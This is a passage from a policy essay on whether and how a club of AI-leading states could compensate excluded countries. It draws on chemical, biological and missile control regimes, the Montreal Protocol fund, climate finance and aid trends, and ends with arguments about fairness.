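How long restraint lasted is a poor measure of whether the recipient was satisfied. Ukraine and Libya handed over things they could not easily replace, so their restraint would probably have continued even if they had come to regret it. North Korea and Iran kept enough equipment and knowledge to resume, and did so when their benefits stopped. A club that looked only at duration would conclude that it should make disarmament irreversible, while an excluded state looking at the same cases would want to keep the means to resume.

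Five bargains are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. They are also a skewed sample, because governments made their largest offers in crises, to states that already had weapons or were suspected of seeking them. The table omits states that never started a programme because they felt safe or had quietly received what they wanted.

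## What did chemical, biological and missile regimes offer outsiders?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) offers its parties help and trading rights, and bars them from selling certain chemicals to states that stay out. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) promises similar cooperation but has very few staff and little money to provide it. The supplier groups that restrict missiles and military electronics never promised outsiders anything, although a few states won concessions by negotiating separately.

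Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lets some parties keep the weapons it bans, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for five states. The CWC took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. It required Russia and the United States to destroy the two largest declared stocks of chemical weapons, which they finished doing in 2017 and 2023 respectively. Because every party gives up the same weapons, the benefits a party receives are mostly an inducement to join rather than compensation for exclusion.

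### Why would a state without chemical weapons join?

A state that has no chemical weapons and no enemies who might use them gains little security from the CWC, but it still has to pass laws, report on its chemical industry and admit inspectors. Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argue that such a state may join only if benefits in another field offset these burdens. They write that for many developing countries, the convention's article on trade and development may be the only reason to sign.

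Article X is more useful to states that do fear an attack. It promises detectors, protective clothing, antidotes, decontamination equipment and advice, but no military defence. The procedure is fast, at least on paper:

1. A party asks for help from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, because it believes that it has suffered a chemical attack or faces the threat of one.
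2. The OPCW's director-general starts an investigation within 24 hours and normally reports within another 72.
3. The Executive Council, made up of 41 states, meets within 24 hours of the report. It then has 24 hours to decide, by simple majority, whether to send more help.

Each party must do at least one of three things: pay into a voluntary fund, agree in advance to supply particular help, or declare what it might provide if asked. Parties must therefore take part, but they can choose how much to give. When it ratified, the United States ruled out paying into the fund, according to conditions that the Acronym Institute reproduces.

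The Chemical Weapons Convention covers trade and development in *Article XI* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), which gives parties the right to "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes. The NPT uses the same phrase for nuclear technology. Article XI also bars parties from keeping restrictions on peaceful chemical trade among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. Like the NPT, it sets no sum or deadline and names nobody to judge whether a party has received enough.

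In practice, the OPCW mostly provides training. Its Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened in May 2023, teaches officials to control trade in chemicals, among other things. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry as an example of benefit-sharing that gives states a reason to take part. States can get this support by joining, but the example doesn't establish whether any joined for that reason.

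### Limits on trade with non-parties

The CWC sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Rautenbach and Kumar describe the rules for each in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | None |
| 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol for textile dyeing, a flame retardant | None since 29 April 2000 |
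| 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene for plastics, triethanolamine for cosmetics and cement | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

Even parties can trade Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and they must tell the OPCW 30 days ahead.

The ban on Schedule 2 trade began three years after the convention took effect. Until then, parties could sell these chemicals to a non-party whose government certified who would use them and for what purpose, and that nobody would pass them on. The delay gave governments time to join before their companies lost suppliers or customers. The ban covers purchases from non-parties as well as sales to them, but it exempts ordinary consumer goods and products containing only a little of a listed chemical.

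The convention required its members to consider further measures for Schedule 3 chemicals after five years. They have kept the certificates and not imposed a ban. A ban would have hurt non-parties much more, since these chemicals go into plastics and cement, but the members' own exporters would also have lost far more business. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, still listed the same three levels of restriction in June 2026.

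A non-party can therefore still buy most of what an ordinary chemical industry needs. An AI club that denied outsiders all advanced chips would impose a much heavier penalty, with fewer exceptions for civilian users.

### Did the trade limits persuade states to join?

In a 2001 decision, the OPCW credited the rules on sales of Schedule 3 chemicals with promoting universal membership. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation, say the same of the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade measures in general. Neither source compares these measures with other reasons for joining.

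The best-documented case is the United States. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records a hearing on 15 April 1997, two weeks before the convention was due to take effect with or without American ratification. Senator Joe Biden pointed out that the United States, under Presidents Reagan and Bush, had insisted on the penalties for non-parties, and that they would now fall on American companies. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department warned that the chemical industry would be at a disadvantage in world markets. The industry exported more than $60 billion of goods a year.

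Even the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which attacked the treaty as a possible "Poison for Peace" programme, accepted that American producers would face stricter export limits if the United States stayed out. The Senate gave its consent on 24 April, five days before the deadline.

However, the chemical industry had been working on the treaty for about 20 years, since long before the penalties became urgent. Frederick Webber, the president of its main association, told the committee that his members supported the treaty because it was the right way to control chemical weapons. He was answering a charge that they wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to rogue states, so he had reason to play down commercial motives. But the trade directly at risk also seems to have been fairly small. Biden counted fewer than 35 American facilities that would come under the Schedule 2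 rules, and about 100 under Schedule 3. The deadline probably helped bring the treaty to a vote that year, but it seems less likely to have changed many senators' views of it.

Trade had less influence on states with serious security fears, for which losing access to a textile chemical was a minor concern. In May 1998, 26 states had not signed the CWC. Zanders and French set aside the small islands and found that about two-thirds of the remaining 17 were in the Middle East, broadly defined, or southern Africa. Several Arab governments wanted to keep the option of chemical weapons as long as Israel stayed outside the NPT. Israel had signed the CWC but would not ratify it, partly because it feared its neighbours' chemical weapons.

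The remaining non-parties fit this explanation. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. All but South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, have been under the Schedule 2 ban since 2000. Syria joined in 2013, but only after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. It later used chemical weapons while a party.

Comparison with the BWC gives more reason to think the CWC's trade limits encouraged states to join. The BWC, in force since 1975, places no limits on trade with non-parties. By 2006 it had about 155 parties, while the CWC, then nine years old, had about 180. The trade limits may have contributed to the difference, but so may the OPCW, which had staff to help governments ratify and ran a campaign to recruit states that had not done so. Both treaties now have around 190 parties, so the trade limits may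 have led states to join sooner without much changing which states eventually joined.

The limits also depend on how well the parties enforce them. The OPCW (2024) reports that in July 2024, 68 percent of parties had complete laws on reporting transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals, while 15 percent had none of the basic legislation it expects of every party. A non-party might be able to buy through one of these countries, much as companies denied advanced chips have looked for sellers in countries with looser controls.

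The regimes probably had the most effect on states that had trade to lose and no strong reason to want the weapon. Similarly, an AI club that cut off chips might persuade a middle power to join if it wanted them mainly for industry, but a rival that expected AI to decide its security would be more likely to build its own supply. The Chemical Weapons Convention promised cooperation but set no amount of funding for it, whereas the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer combined trade limits with a fund for poorer parties.

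### The dispute over the Australia Group

Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Western companies had supplied most of the means to make them. In 1985 exporting countries formed the Australia Group to stop this from happening again. The group has no treaty and no power over its members, which now number more than 40. They agree on lists of sensitive chemicals and equipment, later extended to biological materials, and each member decides which exports to license.

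The Australia Group kept operating after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Its control lists overlap only partly with the convention's schedules, so its members also restrict items that the convention does not. According to Zanders and French, the members' policies in principle treated parties and non-parties to the convention alike, so a state that had destroyed its weapons and opened its factories to inspectors could still need the same export licence as a state that had refused to do either.

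Many developing countries consider this a breach of the bargain. They argue that the CWC already has its own export controls, so a party in good standing should not face a second set written by a group it does not belong to. They rely on Article XI, which requires parties to review their trade rules and make them consistent with the convention. Iran, one of the most persistent critics, has an unusual claim to sympathy because attacks on it led to the group's creation.

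The group's members reply that Article I forbids them to help *anyone*, in any way, to make chemical weapons. The article doesn't say how to meet that duty, and licensing exports is an obvious way. A licence requirement is milder than a ban, since a legitimate buyer can still get approval. When the US Senate agreed to ratification, it required the president to certify that each member of the group considered the group's controls fully compatible with the convention, including Article XI, and had committed to keeping such controls against countries outside the group.

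Much of the legal argument is about which restrictions are "incompatible" with the convention's obligations, since Article XI rules those out. A control that prevents diversion to weapons could well be compatible. The suppliers also have a good practical argument, because Syria's conduct showed that joining a treaty does not prove a state has given up the weapon. But if suppliers treat inspected parties no better than non-parties, states have less reason to accept inspection. The suppliers could have kept their controls and still given parties an advantage, for example by approving parties' purchases unless there was specific evidence of diversion.

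An AI agreement could run into the same dispute. Suppose a restricted party signs in return for access to models, and a few members then tighten their export controls on the chips or software needed to use them. Unless the agreement specifies which national controls must end when a state signs, each side could claim to be keeping its promises.

### The Biological Weapons Convention's missing machinery

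Article X of the BWC promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biology. The wording is almost the same as in the NPT and the CWC, but the BWC has no equivalent of the IAEA or OPCW to act on it. Its support unit of about four people organises meetings and runs a database where states can request or offer help. Most practical assistance comes from national governments and bodies such as the World Health Organization, which would provide much of it without the convention.

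The BWC's promise of help after an attack is also weaker than the CWC's. Under Article VII of the BWC, parties must assist a victim only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation has put it in danger, so any of the five permanent members could veto the decision. Under the CWC, a simple majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can send help after a chemical attack.

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried for years to add a protocol with inspections, declarations and an organisation to run them. Developing countries wanted help in return for accepting checks, so the draft also contained detailed provisions on cooperation. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared inspectors would learn its companies' secrets, and the plans for cooperation collapsed along with those for inspections. Linking the two had given each side a reason to compromise, but it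 also meant that a dispute over one could stop both.

The latest attempt began in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its tasks included designing a mechanism for cooperation and assistance under Article X. The group works by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree on a package that would have created this mechanism and one for scientific advice. It then missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. The next review conference is due by 2027, more than fifty years after the convention took effect.

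The BWC has gained nearly universal membership without delivering much under Article X. A state with no plans for biological weapons gives up little by joining, and it doesn't have to admit inspectors as it would under the chemical weapons ban. The Soviet Union also joined, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. An AI club could attract many signatories while offering little in return if it asked only for a promise that nobody checks, but it would then have little assurance that they were complying.

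### Missile controls and access to space

Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and the parts used to make them. It now has 35 members, which apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and consider less sensitive items case by case. The guidelines don't require members to give up their own missiles, although the United States has often demanded that new members do so.

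A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with changes, deliver a warhead. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) say they don't mean to impede peaceful space programmes, but they restrict much of the technology that such programmes need. Joining the regime doesn't guarantee access to this technology, because members have no duty to sell to one another. The benefits states got for their restraint depended on what they negotiated, as four cases show.

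**South Africa** gave up the most. It had been developing a space launcher closely related to a ballistic missile, but cancelled it in 1993 under American pressure. It destroyed key equipment and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1995. Membership improved its standing with suppliers but did not bring it a replacement launcher. In 1999 an American rocket carried the first South African satellite into orbit. South Africa could still reach space as a customer, much as a state that gave up building AI would still be able to use it under structured access.

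**Brazil** also joined in 1995, but kept its civilian launcher programme. The United States waived sanctions over earlier Russian help to the programme so that Brazil could join. Membership may have made some purchases easier, but all three attempts to launch the rocket failed, the last when it exploded on the ground in 2003 and killed 21 people. Brazil later abandoned the rocket. A separate agreement with the United States in 2000 would have let American companies launch from Brazil's base at Alcântara, provided Brazil didn't spend the income on its own large rockets. Brazil's Congress would not accept those terms, and a revised agreement took effect only in 2019.

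**Ukraine** did better commercially because it had more to sell, having inherited one of the Soviet Union's main rocket factories. In 1998 it withdrew from a contract to supply turbines for Iran's Bushehr nuclear power station, and the United States supported its entry to the MTCR without making it give up all its missiles. From 1999 Sea Launch, a venture that included Boeing, launched satellites on Ukrainian-built rockets. The venture had begun before Ukraine joined the MTCR, so membership doesn't fully explain this business. Ukraine also earned this money with a capability it had kept, whereas a restricted party under NPT+ would have given the capability up.

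India was outside the Missile Technology Control Regime when Russia agreed to sell it advanced rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions in 1992, and the following year Russia dropped the technology transfer but still supplied finished engines. India used them while it developed its own, which first flew successfully in 2014, and it joined the regime in 2016. Being denied the technology delayed India by about two decades. An AI developer might likewise sell answers while withholding the means to produce them, and a capable customer might keep working on a substitute.

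None of these states received a standard package for joining. The terms followed their bargaining power, as one would expect from Verdier's account of separate offers to different states. But four cases can't establish a rule, particularly since the United States was pursuing other aims in each.

### CoCom and Wassenaar

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom to keep military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The targets received no compensation, but a target could sometimes get easier terms if it became useful to the West or changed sides. CoCom relaxed its controls on China in the 1980s, when Western governments saw China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. It took Hungary off its list of targets in 1992, after Hungary introduced its own export controls.

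Neutral states were in a different position, because they could buy Western technology and resell it to the East. American law offered easier licensing to countries that adopted controls comparable to CoCom's, and several neutral countries did so. This exchange shows that a club can reward outsiders for guarding a technology. But the neutral countries got the technology, as countries would have under the Diffusion Rule, so their case is a poor guide to what would satisfy a state denied it.

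The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members exchange information about sales of weapons and sensitive technology, but each decides for itself what to export. Unlike CoCom, which mainly targeted the Soviet Union, Wassenaar has no agreed target, and Russia is a member. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that most observers consider Wassenaar very successful. That may be a fair judgement of its shared lists and information exchange, but it overstates how well Wassenaar keeps technology from a determined buyer. Members update the lists by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues note that other states have accused Russia of blocking updates.

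Wassenaar offers outsiders no benefits in return for restraint. It admitted a wide range of states, which made it less divisive than CoCom but left it unable to act against any one of them. An AI club that admitted China would face the same trade-off if it made decisions by consensus.

### Which of these regimes resemble an AI club?

| Regime | Did the holders give up the weapon or technology? | Who received benefits? | Was delivery obligatory? | Penalty for staying out |
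|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Parties | Some help after an attack; no fixed amount of aid or trade | No trade in Schedules 1 and 2; certificates for Schedule 3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, though the Soviet Union cheated | Parties, mostly on paper | General duty, no amount | None |
| Australia Group | Not under the group's own rules; the two conventions ban the weapons | No special benefits for outsiders | No | Export licences, even for parties to the conventions |
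| MTCR | No | Some new members, through separate deals | No | Near-ban on buying large rockets |
| CoCom | No | Members, and neutral states that copied its controls | No | Embargo on communist states |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | No special benefits for outsiders | No | Whatever each member decides |
| NPT, for comparison | No, for five states | Restricted parties, and some non-parties through the IAEA | General duty, no amount | Limits on nuclear trade, except for India |

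The chemical and biological conventions are the least like an NPT+ club, because they impose the same ban on every member. The CWC is a better model for MIRI's draft treaty, under which the leading states would also stop and non-parties would lose access to chips. Its record provides little evidence about whether states would accept permanent exclusion while others kept the technology. Although the weapons ban applies equally to all parties, they have argued for almost thirty years about unequal treatment in trade.

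The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) most closely resembles an AI non-proliferation club. Its strongest members keep their missiles, try to stop others from acquiring them, and sell outsiders launch services that meet many of their civilian needs. But outsiders have not promised to forgo missiles, and they receive no regular compensation. CoCom was closer to current American chip controls. It had a list of target countries and offered better terms to countries that helped enforce its restrictions.

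Space launches are an encouraging precedent up to a point. A country without its own rockets can pay a foreign provider to launch its satellite, and the satellite usually keeps working even if the two countries' governments later fall out. It can also choose between launch companies in several countries, some of them outside the MTCR. But a country that relied on a club's AI would need the service every day, and it would have no other supplier if the club succeeded in preventing proliferation.

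## Would club members pay, and keep paying?

A club of rich states could afford to compensate the poorest countries, but those countries would have little reason to expect the money to keep coming. Governments have paid fairly reliably for one narrow purpose, replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They met a much larger promise on climate finance two years late and still argue about what counts towards it. In 2025 they cut development aid by more than in any previous year.

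### How much money might excluded states need?

Nobody has published a budget for NPT+, but the IMF's estimate that restricted access to AI would cost the affected economies about 1 percent of GDP gives a rough sense of scale. Low-income countries and the mostly poor "rest of the world" group in the IMF data produce about 7 percent of the world's roughly $120 trillion in annual output, so 1 percent of their GDP is about $84 billion a year. If the United States and China formed the club and owed every other economy, including Europe and Japan, 1 percent of its GDP, the bill would be about $700 billion a year, which is about what Brookings expects five American companies to spend in 2026.

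These sums could easily be wrong by a large factor. Structured access would reduce the bill by restoring much of the lost productivity, while truly transformative AI would increase it.

The table compares them with money that governments already provide each year. The aid figure comes from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Aid and climate finance overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

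| Annual flow | Amount |
|---|---|
| OPCW's whole budget, including inspections | Under €100 million |
| IAEA technical cooperation, 2024 | €135 million |
| New money for the Montreal Protocol's fund, average for 2027–29 | $120 million |
| 1 percent of GDP for the poorest economies | $84 billion |
| Climate finance for developing countries, 2024 | $136.7 billion |
| Development aid, 2025 | $174.3 billion |
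| 1 percent of GDP for every state except the United States and China | $700 billion |

AI companies could not yet pay the larger sums out of their own sales. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and lost money. Nvidia, which sells the chips, had revenue of about $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Many AI companies prefer to quote a run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This is a poor basis for promising money now, because a company that took in $2 billion in December has a run rate of $24 billion even if it took in only $13 billion over the whole year.

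### Who would owe it?

O'Keefe would require the states that gain most from AI to contribute, but he warns that arms control bodies have had persistent trouble raising money. A second rule would charge states according to their income, as the UN does for its regular budget. A third would charge the states that exclude others. If the club consisted of the United States and China, those two would pay most of the money under all three rules.

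Several of the usual aid donors would be outside the club and would have claims to compensation themselves. They include Germany, which gave the most aid in 2025 ($29.1 billion, just ahead of the United States at $29.0 billion), as well as Japan, Britain and France.

If the two members split the $84 billion in proportion to GDP, the United States would owe about $50 billion a year and China about $34 billion. The American share would be affordable, at about 0.17 percent of the country's output, but it would be 1.7 times all the aid the United States gave in 2025.

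### How the Montreal Protocol pays for replacing chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and developing countries did not want to help repair it by paying more for refrigerators. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund. Both then joined, although the protocol's limits on trade with non-parties gave them another reason to join.

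The Multilateral Fund, which opened in 1991, pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemical. In a typical case:

1. A developing country proposes a project, usually with the help of a UN agency or the World Bank.
2. The fund's staff estimate the cost of new equipment, training and a limited period of higher running costs, and subtract any savings.
3. A committee of seven developing and seven developed countries approves the project. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group.
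4. For longer plans, the fund pays in stages as the country shows that it has cut its use of the chemical.

Suppose a refrigerator factory needs new machines costing $1 million and a coolant that costs an extra $150,000 a year. If the committee agrees to cover two years of coolant and expects the new machines to save $100,000 in electricity, the factory gets $1.2 million. The fund also refused to pay for converting any capacity for the older chemicals that a company had installed after July 1995. This stopped companies from building factories just to be paid for converting them. An AI club would face the same moral hazard.

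The Multilateral Fund has achieved impressive results with small sums. From 1991 to 2025, according to its report *Pioneering environmental change*, governments pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund approved $4.49 billion and disbursed $3.90 billion. Its projects eliminated about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone, or about $7,600 disbursed per tonne. The real cost per tonne was probably a little lower, because some of the money paid for work on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not harm ozone. National bans also contributed to the reduction.

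Even this fund now gets less than its experts think it needs. A technical panel estimated that it would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–29 (allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026)). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money and $335 million was left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)). The large unspent balance suggests that slow spending was part of the problem, so the gap may be less harmful than it first appears.

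### Why forgone AI is harder to price

An engineer can compare a factory before and after it changes coolant. The factory still makes refrigerators, so the fund doesn't need to estimate what refrigeration is worth to the country. Most of the cost also ends once the new machines are running. The technical panel expects the fund's needs to fall to between $600 million and $700 million for 2033–35.

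Nobody can observe the economy an excluded country would have had if it had built its own AI. The IMF's estimates for sub-Saharan Africa differ tenfold even before accounting for exclusion. The loss from exclusion could also grow every year as the members' technology improved. The rich parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up ozone-depleting chemicals themselves, while an AI club would ask others to forgo a technology it intended to keep.

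A club could still use the fund's method for narrower costs. It could pay to adapt a model to a local language, move a ministry's software to an approved service or retrain engineers whose project the agreement had closed. Invoices would show what these cost. These payments would cover the cost of adjusting to exclusion but not the profits, growth and power a state had given up.

### The $100 billion climate promise

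In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. They mobilised $83 billion in 2020 and $90 billion in 2021, then passed the target in 2022 with $115.9 billion. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). At least by their own count, donors have kept the promise better than its reputation suggests.

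Loans, which have to be repaid, made up 73 percent of public climate finance in 2023 and 67 percent in 2024, and the OECD counts them at face value. Suppose a country borrows $100 million without interest, repays it all after ten years and would otherwise have borrowed at 5 percent. The loan is worth about as much to that country as a gift of $39 million, but the lender can report $100 million. A loan on ordinary commercial terms would be worth roughly nothing as a gift, and the lender could still report the full amount.

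Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025*, written with the charity CARE, estimates that the finance reported for 2022 was worth only $28–35 billion. The estimate counts the benefit of a loan rather than its face value and discounts projects that are only partly about climate. Oxfam and CARE campaign for more grants, and their discounts require judgement, but counting loans at face value does overstate the help they provide. They also calculate that climate projects take up about a quarter of aid budgets, so some of the "new" money may have replaced other aid.

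Lenders have a partial defence, since about three-quarters of bilateral loans had better terms than the market offered, according to Argus Media. A cheap loan can suit a wind farm that will earn money, but it suits a sea wall much less well. Development banks charged more, and Eurodad's *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans* puts the share of multilateral loans on favourable terms at only about a quarter. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in climate finance in 2024, about 7 percent of the total.

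Governments also disagree about who should pay for climate finance. Western states want contributions from countries that have grown rich but still count as developing, such as China and Saudi Arabia (Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026)). The successor goal is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, more than twice the 2024 total. The UN climate conference of November 2026 ended without an overall agreement, and a proposed figure of $120 billion a year for adapting to climate change was dropped from the text (ETV Bharat's *COP31* (2026)).

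An AI club would have even more room to overstate its compensation. Suppose it gives a country access to a model at a list price of $1 billion, and the computing for the full allowance costs $100 million. The club could report $1 billion in compensation even if the country used only a tenth of its allowance, at a real cost of about $10 million. A promise of a given sum would mean little unless the parties first agreed how to value access, loans and equipment.

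### What recent budgets and UN proposals suggest

Governments would have to start a large AI compensation programme while they are cutting other transfers. Aid fell by 23.1 percent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. It fell from 0.34 to 0.26 percent of donors' national income. American aid fell by 56.9 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the decline, according to IISD's *ODA in historic decline*.

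The United States also seems unlikely to pay. In 2025 it closed USAID, its main aid agency, and cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund. President Trump has dismissed AI's risks as a "hoax" and told the UN in September 2026 that they were vastly overblown (The Straits Times). An administration that doubts the danger has little reason to pay other states for restraint. It does want other countries to use American AI, and in July 2025 it ordered agencies to promote exports of complete packages of chips, models and software, with government-backed credit. Any offer it made to excluded states soon would probably be loans to buy American products.

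This could change with a new president or a serious accident. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe a little over 1 percent of its output each year for about four years because it feared Soviet influence there. Congress can approve very large transfers when it sees a strategic purpose. But the plan was meant to strengthen its recipients and ended on schedule, while an AI club would need to pay for as long as exclusion lasted.

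The UN's plans are far smaller. In 2024 its members asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary funding options for AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. The goal in his July 2025 report is for every country to have a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). The UN progress page *Objective 5.9* lists the task as completed, but the task was only to submit the report.

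In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, a figure GDN Online also reports. This seems to be a single fundraising target rather than an annual budget. Divided equally among the 134 members of the G-77, it would give each about $22 million. No government appears to have made a large pledge so far. The UN is also a weak guarantor at present. In January 2026 Guterres warned that it risked "imminent financial collapse" because of unpaid contributions (Franczak and Abrar, 2026, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*).

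### Could a club tie its own hands?

Members could make their promises more believable by giving up some control over the money in advance.

Paying early is the simplest way to protect recipients if a club member later changes its mind. A government can't take back money the recipient has already spent on a power station, but it can freeze money the recipient keeps in that government's country, as the United States did with about $7 billion of Afghanistan's reserves in 2021. The club would also want something irreversible in exchange for paying early.

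An **endowed trust fund** would protect recipients from annual budget votes by spending only its investment returns. The United Nations University already relies on an endowment. But the first payment would have to be very large. A fund that could safely spend 4 percent a year would need $2.1 trillion to provide $84 billion annually. At that rate, Guterres's $3 billion would provide $120 million a year, slightly less than the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Members could still freeze the investments, so the fund would be safer if it spread them across several countries, including some outside the club.

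**Automatic levies** need much less money at the start. A 5 percent charge on Nvidia's revenue would have raised almost $11 billion in the year to January 2026. The strongest precedent is the UN body that compensated victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. It took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and had paid out $52.4 billion by 2022. But the Security Council imposed that levy on a defeated state. Nobody could impose one on the United States or China, and a club member could repeal its own levy with an ordinary law.

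A levy can also fall short even if everyone keeps their promises. The UN's Adaptation Fund was meant to get part of its money from a 2 percent share of certain carbon credits, but the price of those credits collapsed and the fund came to depend on donations. In November 2026 it received pledges of $50.2 million against an annual target of $300 million, with nothing from the United States, Britain or France, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. Revenue from a levy on chips could fall in the same way if better algorithms reduced demand for them.

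**Shares in AI companies** would pay dividends without a new vote each year, so recipients would still get money if legislators forgot to renew other payments. Shares would offer less protection against a government determined to keep the gains, which could freeze them, tax the dividends heavily, or take over the most advanced work and run it without profit. A company could also move its best models into a new business that the recipients did not own.

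With **independent release**, members would deposit money with a trustee, who would pay the recipient once inspectors confirmed it had complied. That would have helped in the North Korean case, where Congress later added its own conditions. Five years of payments at $84 billion a year would require a deposit of $420 billion, more than twice all the aid that donors gave in 2025. Members could refuse to refill the account when it ran low. They could also put personal pressure on the trustee, as the United States did to judges of the International Criminal Court by sanctioning them in 2025.

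The most credible arrangement would probably combine a fund that holds a few years of payments outside the members' territory, a levy that refills the fund, and a trustee who decides on payments. This would give recipients time to react if a member stopped paying. It could not force a superpower to pay for decades, and it would work much better for a programme of $3 billion a year than for one of $84 billion.

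### Who would get the money inside a recipient state?

Even if the club pays in full, the people harmed by exclusion may see little of the money. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2020), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, studied 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid. In quarters when aid arrived, these countries' bank deposits in offshore havens rose by about 7.5 percent of the aid. The data did not show who owned the accounts, but the owners were probably elites, since ordinary citizens of poor countries rarely bank offshore.

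Outside control of the account does not solve this. From 1996 to 2003, Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the UN's oil-for-food programme, and the money went into a UN-controlled account. Saddam Hussein's government still obtained about $1.8 billion by demanding kickbacks and surcharges from the companies involved, according to an inquiry led by Paul Volcker. Most of the money did buy food, medicine and other supplies.

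The club could pay citizens directly, for instance by mobile phone. This would leave officials fewer chances to steal, though they might still control the list of recipients. The payments could be very small. In a country of 50 million people with a GDP of $50 billion, 1 percent of GDP would be $10 per person each year. Spending the same $500 million on clinics, electricity or schools might do more good, particularly where people could not otherwise use AI. But a government that no longer has to pay for clinics can spend that money elsewhere, including on its army or a secret AI programme.

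Paying people directly also makes it harder to buy restraint. The government decides whether to sign and comply, and a ruler who gets nothing from the deal has less reason to do either. Paying through the ruler may therefore do more to change the state's conduct but less to compensate its people. The club could split the payment, giving the treasury enough to make the agreement attractive and sending the rest to public services, with published accounts and independent audits. A corrupt government would demand a larger share for the treasury, and the club would be tempted to agree if that government were close to building transformative AI.

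## Would compensation make exclusion fair?

Compensation could make exclusion fairer, but it probably couldn't make a permanent AI club fair. Money can replace lost income, but it can't give a state a say in the rules or justify letting some states keep building what others have promised never to build. There are four main views of what the club owes: it must compensate excluded states for the losses it imposes; it need only pay enough to win their consent; no payment is enough without equal standing; or it owes little, because it makes everyone safer.

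Most of the relevant arguments come from disputes over nuclear weapons. Harald Müller, who headed the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, argues in the Hiroshima Report (2013) that governments, like people, become angry and stop cooperating when they feel unjustly treated. He finds that states disagree about how much nuclear help developing countries should get, and whether need or the market should decide who gets it. They also disagree about procedure, because exporters write the trade rules in groups that most developing countries have not joined.

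### Repaying a loss

A government that floods a valley to build a dam owes the farmers for their land, even if the dam is a good idea. The case for compensating excluded states is similar and has three premises: the state would have been better off if the club had left it alone, it was entitled to what it lost, and the club caused the loss. None of these requires the state to have signed the agreement, so a non-party can claim for any losses the club's controls caused it. A restricted party can also claim for what it gave up by signing.

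The premise about entitlement is the weakest. Joseph Nye, who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, wrote in the Taipei Times (2005) that a state might be free to accept nuclear risks if only its own people bore them, but that third parties may reject risks imposed on them. If building transformative AI endangers neighbouring states, a state has no right to build it and is owed no compensation for being barred, just as a factory is not compensated for the profits it would have made by poisoning a river.

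This objection applies only to the dangerous part of what the state gives up. Exclusion could also deprive it of medical tools and better-run factories that would have harmed nobody. The club's members also run the same risks. If they may continue because they are careful enough, other states can reasonably ask for a chance to show that they would be equally careful.

### Paying for consent

On this view, a bargain that both sides freely accept is fair because governments know their own interests, so nobody needs to measure the loss from exclusion. The club therefore owes a state that accepts restrictions under the agreement whatever the agreement specifies, and owes nothing to a state that hasn't joined it.

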